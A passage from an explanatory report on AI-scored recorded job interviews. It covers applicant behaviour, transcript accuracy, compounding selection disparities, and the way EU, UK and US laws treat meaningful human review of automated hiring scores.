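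An employer that keeps AI scoring can instead tell applicants what the AI will look for and which qualities it will rate. When the Georgia researchers did this, applicants behaved as authentically as those who expected a human, Melancon reports. Some of the harm seems to come from not knowing what the assessor wants, so a notice about human review should also state what the reviewers will be marking.

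Naming a reviewer may encourage candidates to tailor their answers to that person. Orji gave half of 160 participants only an evaluator's name, and the other half a LinkedIn profile showing an interest in sustainability. Those who saw the profile mentioned faking less often, but they tried harder to please the evaluator and focused more on fitting the organisation and less on fitting the job. A bank that wants to hear about adaptability would do better to describe the review team and the rubric than to name a reviewer.

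A recorded interview won't feel like a conversation, even if everyone believes the notice. In the same experiment, nearly half the participants described the format as awkward or disorienting. Young jobseekers interviewed for University of Sussex's *Automated job interviews and the implications for young jobseekers* (2021) spoke of "becoming robotic", and more so as the process became more automated. The researchers also found some of this rigidity in recorded interviews that used no AI to judge applicants.

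### Applicants who don't finish

The bank's figure of 240 completed recordings from 300 invitations may be optimistic. If the completion rate were 40%, as in the Monash experiment, the bank would get 120 submissions, and its reviewers would assess 12% of applicants instead of 24%.

Promising human review probably wouldn't bring back many of the applicants who drop out. Even if expecting an AI really did have a three-percentage-point effect at Monash, that would amount to nine people in 300. Inviting all 300 to a live interview instead would bring in 84 more, at the Monash rate of 68%.

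HireVue's 4% opt-out figure covers people who chose a route without AI. It leaves out anyone who closed the page and never came back, so it doesn't measure withdrawal.

The bank can record where people stop. If they leave on the consent page, they may object to the recording or to what they think will happen to it. If they leave after the practice question, the cause is more likely to be equipment or nerves. The bank should also compare completion rates between groups, since women at Monash finished less often than men. Offering a live interview to people who don't want to record is the surest remedy. For 60 unfinished applications, this could take 15 hours at 15 minutes each, which is easier for the bank to manage than for an employer with 10,000 applicants.

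### Transcripts, summaries and list order

HireVue claims "near-human accuracy on a variety of accents and dialects" for its transcripts, including those of unscored recordings. It doesn't give error rates for each accent, and average accuracy can be high even when some speakers' transcripts are poor.

Ten minutes of speech at 150 words a minute is 1,500 words, so a transcript with 5% of the words wrong has 75 errors, and one with 20% wrong has 300. Even a single error can matter if it changes the meaning of an answer. Suppose Farida says that she couldn't reach her participants, and the software writes "could". A reviewer with only the transcript would wonder why she rebuilt the study.

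An employer can measure how transcript accuracy varies between speakers before it lets reviewers rely on transcripts. Staff with a range of accents, and if possible some with speech or hearing disabilities, could record sample answers. Someone then corrects the transcripts and counts the errors for each speaker. If the error rates differ much, reviewers should watch the recordings and use the text only to find a passage again. Reviewers may still find an unfamiliar accent hard to follow or mark the candidate down for it, and training should address this.

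HireVue's Interview Insights writes summaries from the transcribed answers, which adds a second source of error. The summaries also leave out detail that reviewers need to apply the rubric. "Adapted her project after losing access to participants" accurately summarizes Farida's answer, but it would fit an answer worth 2 as well as one worth 4, because it doesn't include what she did about the problem. An employer could measure the effect of using summaries by having one group mark 100 old answers from summaries and another mark the same answers from recordings.

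List order can affect the result without any AI. Suppose the bank has 60 places at the next stage and reviewers judge 35% of submissions good enough. If they work down the list and stop when they have 60 names, they will stop after about 171 submissions:

60 ÷ 0.35 = 171

Nobody would watch the other 69. If the platform lists people by completion date, those at the bottom finished last. They may include people who had to borrow a laptop or wait a week for the bank to arrange captions.

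Reviewers should therefore finish all 240 before the bank chooses anyone, and each should see them in a different random order. The bank can then check whether applicants who came late in a reviewer's list got lower marks. Because the orders are random, there should be no other systematic reason for a difference.

### How small differences add up

An employer that checks only its reviewers can miss a disparity that built up earlier. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the bank:

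| Stage | Men | Women | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited after the CV screen | 165 of 500 | 135 of 500 | 0.82 |
| Finished recording | 136 of 165 | 104 of 135 | 0.93 |
| Advanced by reviewers | 36 of 136 | 24 of 104 | 0.87 |
| Whole process | 36 of 500 | 24 of 500 | 0.67 |

Each stage passes the 0.8 test, but the process as a whole fails it. The ratios multiply, so a modest gap at each of three stages becomes a large one by the end. Even if the reviewers had advanced men and women at the same rate, the overall ratio would have been about 0.76, still below 0.8. The bank can discover the overall gap only if it keeps records for everyone who applied, including the 700 people it never invited and the 60 who didn't finish.

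## When the law counts human review as real

The legal duties Farida's bank owed her can depend on whether anyone watched her recording. Some laws apply only when software decides without real human involvement, so an employer can fall outside them by reviewing scores properly. Others apply whenever a score affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. The hardest cases are those in which the reviewer does something between weighing a score and merely approving it.

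### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The preamble gives the example of online recruiting "without any human intervention". Article 22 therefore covers an employer that rejects everyone who scores below a pass mark without opening their recordings.

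The employer might reply that the software only produces a number and a person decides what to do with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it gave her the score and a broad description of the method, but said the weightings were a trade secret and that lenders made the decisions.

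The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that the woman might get no explanation of her score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

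*Who is making the (automated) decisions*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that generate scores for others. The ruling may not apply directly to interview platforms, because SCHUFA was responsible for its own scoring, whereas a platform usually scores applicants on an employer's behalf. A court might therefore treat the scoring and the employer's use of it as one process. The employer would still have to show that its reviewers weren't simply following the score.

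The CJEU didn't say how much influence counts as strong. An employer that has tested its reviewers with and without the score would at least have evidence of how much the score influences them.

Article 22 allows fully automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis for hiring decisions. Capasso, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that applicants may agree because they fear losing their chance at the job.

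A person's involvement also has to be meaningful. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that staff review of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. A recruiter who approves a list of rejections without opening a recording would be in a similar position.

### Oversight as a duty in the EU's AI Act

As Capasso and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act classes AI used to recruit or select candidates, or to determine university admission, as high-risk. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow, and human review is not grounds for an exemption.

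Vendors must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for over-reliance, though the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness alone may not help much. Employers and universities must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that the system is in use.

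These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and this exemption would probably cover plain transcription. It doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and rating someone's adaptability from their answers is almost certainly profiling.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

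Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

If the human review fails the test, the consequences are milder in Britain than in the EU. British law now generally permits automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

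The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, has long said in its guidance that human involvement must be active rather than a token gesture. The person must review the decision before it takes effect and be able to change it. In November 2024 the regulator reported on its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools and made nearly 300 recommendations. It found that some tools guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names, and that others let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A reviewer can't correct that filtering by reviewing the remaining candidates carefully.

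### Four American approaches

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion but not university admissions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretion. The law applies to screening as well as final hiring decisions, so an employer can't avoid it just by having people choose from a shortlist that software produced.

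Under the department's rules, a score substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law doesn't apply to an employer that counts the score as one of several equally weighted factors. It also doesn't apply to an employer that uses the platform only to transcribe interviews, because the rules specifically exclude transcription.

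Employers covered by the law must have an annual independent bias audit that compares scores or selection rates by sex and race. They must publish a summary of the audit and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice. DCWP notes that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though discrimination law might.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act is unusual because it deals specifically with recorded interviews. An employer that uses AI to analyse them must first explain how the AI works and get consent, even if a person reviews the score. National Law Review, a legal news site, also describes the explanation and consent requirement. If an employer relies solely on the AI to choose who gets an in-person interview, it must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state.

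A separate amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect in January 2026. It requires employers that use AI in hiring to tell applicants, and it bans uses that have a discriminatory effect. It has no exception for AI that only advises a person. Its definition of AI includes software that generates content or recommendations, so an employer that turns off scores but keeps AI summaries may still have to give notice.

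**California.** Two sets of state rules treat human review differently. The privacy rules, which cover most larger for-profit businesses, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Human review exempts an employer from these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Employers that were already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply.

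California's employment-discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover software that only helps a person decide. An employer that reviews submissions carefully may therefore fall outside the privacy rules but still have to follow the employment rules, which require it to keep the records for four years.

**Colorado.** In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act shortly before it was due to start, so the earlier law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

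Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers employment and education. It applies if a score is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking applicants or narrowing the choice. It excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person and produce no score, ranking or other inference that influences the decision. A plain transcript should therefore be excluded, but a summary of which rubric behaviours an applicant has shown might not be, because it makes an inference about the applicant.

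An employer within the law must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the software. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines in more detail than most. The reviewer must:

- have authority to change the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
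- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the software's output; and
- know what the software is for, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its result.

For Farida, the primary evidence would be her recording. Watching it can reveal errors that studying the score would not. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who spoke only German and got 6 out of 9 for English from an AI interview app, an error anyone who played the recording would have noticed.

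Colorado's right to human review has limits. The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and doesn't have to correct a score the applicant disputes. The review also comes after the rejection, when the bank may already have filled its places.

### Opening 50 submissions out of 400

Suppose a recruiter sees 400 submissions ranked by score, opens the top 50 and approves 40. She has rejected 10 people after opening their recordings, and 350 without opening anything. The unopened submissions account for 97% of the rejections:

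350 ÷ 360 = 97%

The table compares her process with one in which reviewers see the score but watch and evaluate every submission. An employer that turned scoring off would be outside all these AI rules, as long as no other AI feature or earlier screen assessed its applicants.

| Rule | Reviewers weigh the score for all 400 | Recruiter opens only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside, unless they draw strongly on it | Inside for the other 350 |
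| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Inside | Inside, with doubtful oversight |
| UK automated-decision rules | Outside if their involvement is meaningful | Probably inside for the other 350 |
| New York City | Inside if the score outweighs every other factor | Inside |
| Illinois video interview law | Inside | Inside, and may have to report race and ethnicity |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Inside | Inside |
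| California privacy rules | Outside if reviewers meet all three conditions | Inside for the other 350 |
| California employment rules | Inside | Inside |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Inside if the score affects the outcome | Inside |

These are interpretations of the rules, and no court has ruled on this exact case. The recruiter could argue that a person rejected the other 350 because she decided to stop at 50, but she made that choice without considering any of them individually. She didn't open Farida's submission because the software ranked it 300th, and she would have opened it if it had been ranked 30th.

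The recruiter approved 80% of the 50 submissions she opened, which doesn't prove that she rubber-stamped the list. But if the playback log showed that she spent 20 seconds on each, she'd struggle to show under any of these laws that she had weighed the evidence.

If scoring had been off and the list had instead been in random order, the rules on automated decisions probably wouldn't apply. The recruiter would still have ignored 350 people, but no software would have evaluated them. These laws limit the influence of software but don't guarantee that anyone will watch an applicant's recording.

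### Discrimination law when people decide

Discrimination law still applies when an employer switches AI scoring off. In the United States, a hiring practice can be unlawful, even if nobody meant to discriminate, when it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. British and EU law have a similar concept, called indirect discrimination. If the bank's reviewers invite 17% of men and 13% of women, the bank may have to justify its questions, rubric and marking.

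Capasso and colleagues explain how neutral information can stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, marking applicants down for a gap in their work history may disadvantage women, who more often take time out to care for others. Their examples concern algorithms, but a person who marks down the same gap produces the same result. Employers can also break the law by failing to accommodate a disabled applicant, and the complaint against Intuit and HireVue includes this allegation.

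Under Colorado's new law, an employer that keeps the AI score can't defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of automated technology or its compliance with the new law's requirements. A contract also can't make the vendor cover the employer's liability for the employer's own discrimination, or make the employer cover the vendor's.

The most closely watched American case on hiring-software vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and employers rejected him every time. One rejection allegedly came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers control their hiring decisions.

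In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as an agent of those employers, because its software allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for his age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. That order didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. If Mobley wins, vendors will find it harder to avoid liability by saying that their customers make the final decision.

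Federal enforcement has become less likely since then. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes, although applicants can still sue. The order doesn't affect allegations of direct age discrimination, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's earlier claim that a tutoring company used software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. That case was settled, according to Consumer Reports.

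European employers may find it hard to check their own results for bias. *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* (Keita, 2025) describes a panel of specialists who pointed out that privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Act's exception to this restriction mainly covers testing before a system is in use. One research project has proposed letting organisations calculate results jointly without revealing applicants' data to each other.

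### What enforcement has found

New York has the longest record, and it isn't encouraging. About two months after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found only five companies that had published audit results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Those figures don't show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used scoring software, while others may have decided that their software didn't substantially assist anyone. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. The study calls this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer is exempt or that it is ignoring the law.

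According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025. The auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

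The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. All 32 had already published audits, so the recheck couldn't show how many other employers should have published one but hadn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to research why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

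Relying on complaints is a particular problem here. Keita's panel observed that people rarely complain about algorithms, partly because they don't know enough about what happened and partly because the likely result doesn't seem worth the effort. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt won't notify applicants, so they have even less reason to suspect that software scored them.

Colorado could have the same problem. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give employers 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if the violation can be fixed. The law provides $46,190 for the first year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post.

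### Whether an exemption encourages nominal review

Critics argue that exempting human decisions gives employers a reason to add a person who does very little. Suppose the employer with 400 submissions has someone glance at each score for ten seconds and click "approve". That takes about 67 minutes, compared with 67 hours to watch ten minutes of every applicant's answers. If both count as human review, the employer can avoid notices and audits with about an hour's work, and its applicants are no better off than if the software had decided alone.

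Defenders of an exemption reply that the law should define review properly. California's and Colorado's definitions wouldn't cover someone who clicks "approve" after considering only the score. If the exemption were removed altogether, the law would also treat an employer that pays for 67 hours of viewing the same as one that pays for none, so the first employer would have less reason to pay.

That reply is convincing about what the law should require, but less so about what employers will do. A regulator can check a reviewer's training and authority from documents, but will find it much harder to establish whether the reviewer defaults to the software, particularly as people in the experiments judged their own reliance on advice poorly. Playback logs and tests with hidden scores would help, but none of these laws clearly requires an employer to produce them.

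Colorado's approach seems better than New York's because a quick human check doesn't by itself remove the duty to tell applicants about the score. Employers can still try to avoid that duty by claiming that the score made no real difference. The attorney general can adopt rules on what counts as influence, and those rules could presume that a score affected the outcome whenever reviewers saw it before deciding. An employer that disagreed would then have to produce evidence that it hadn't.
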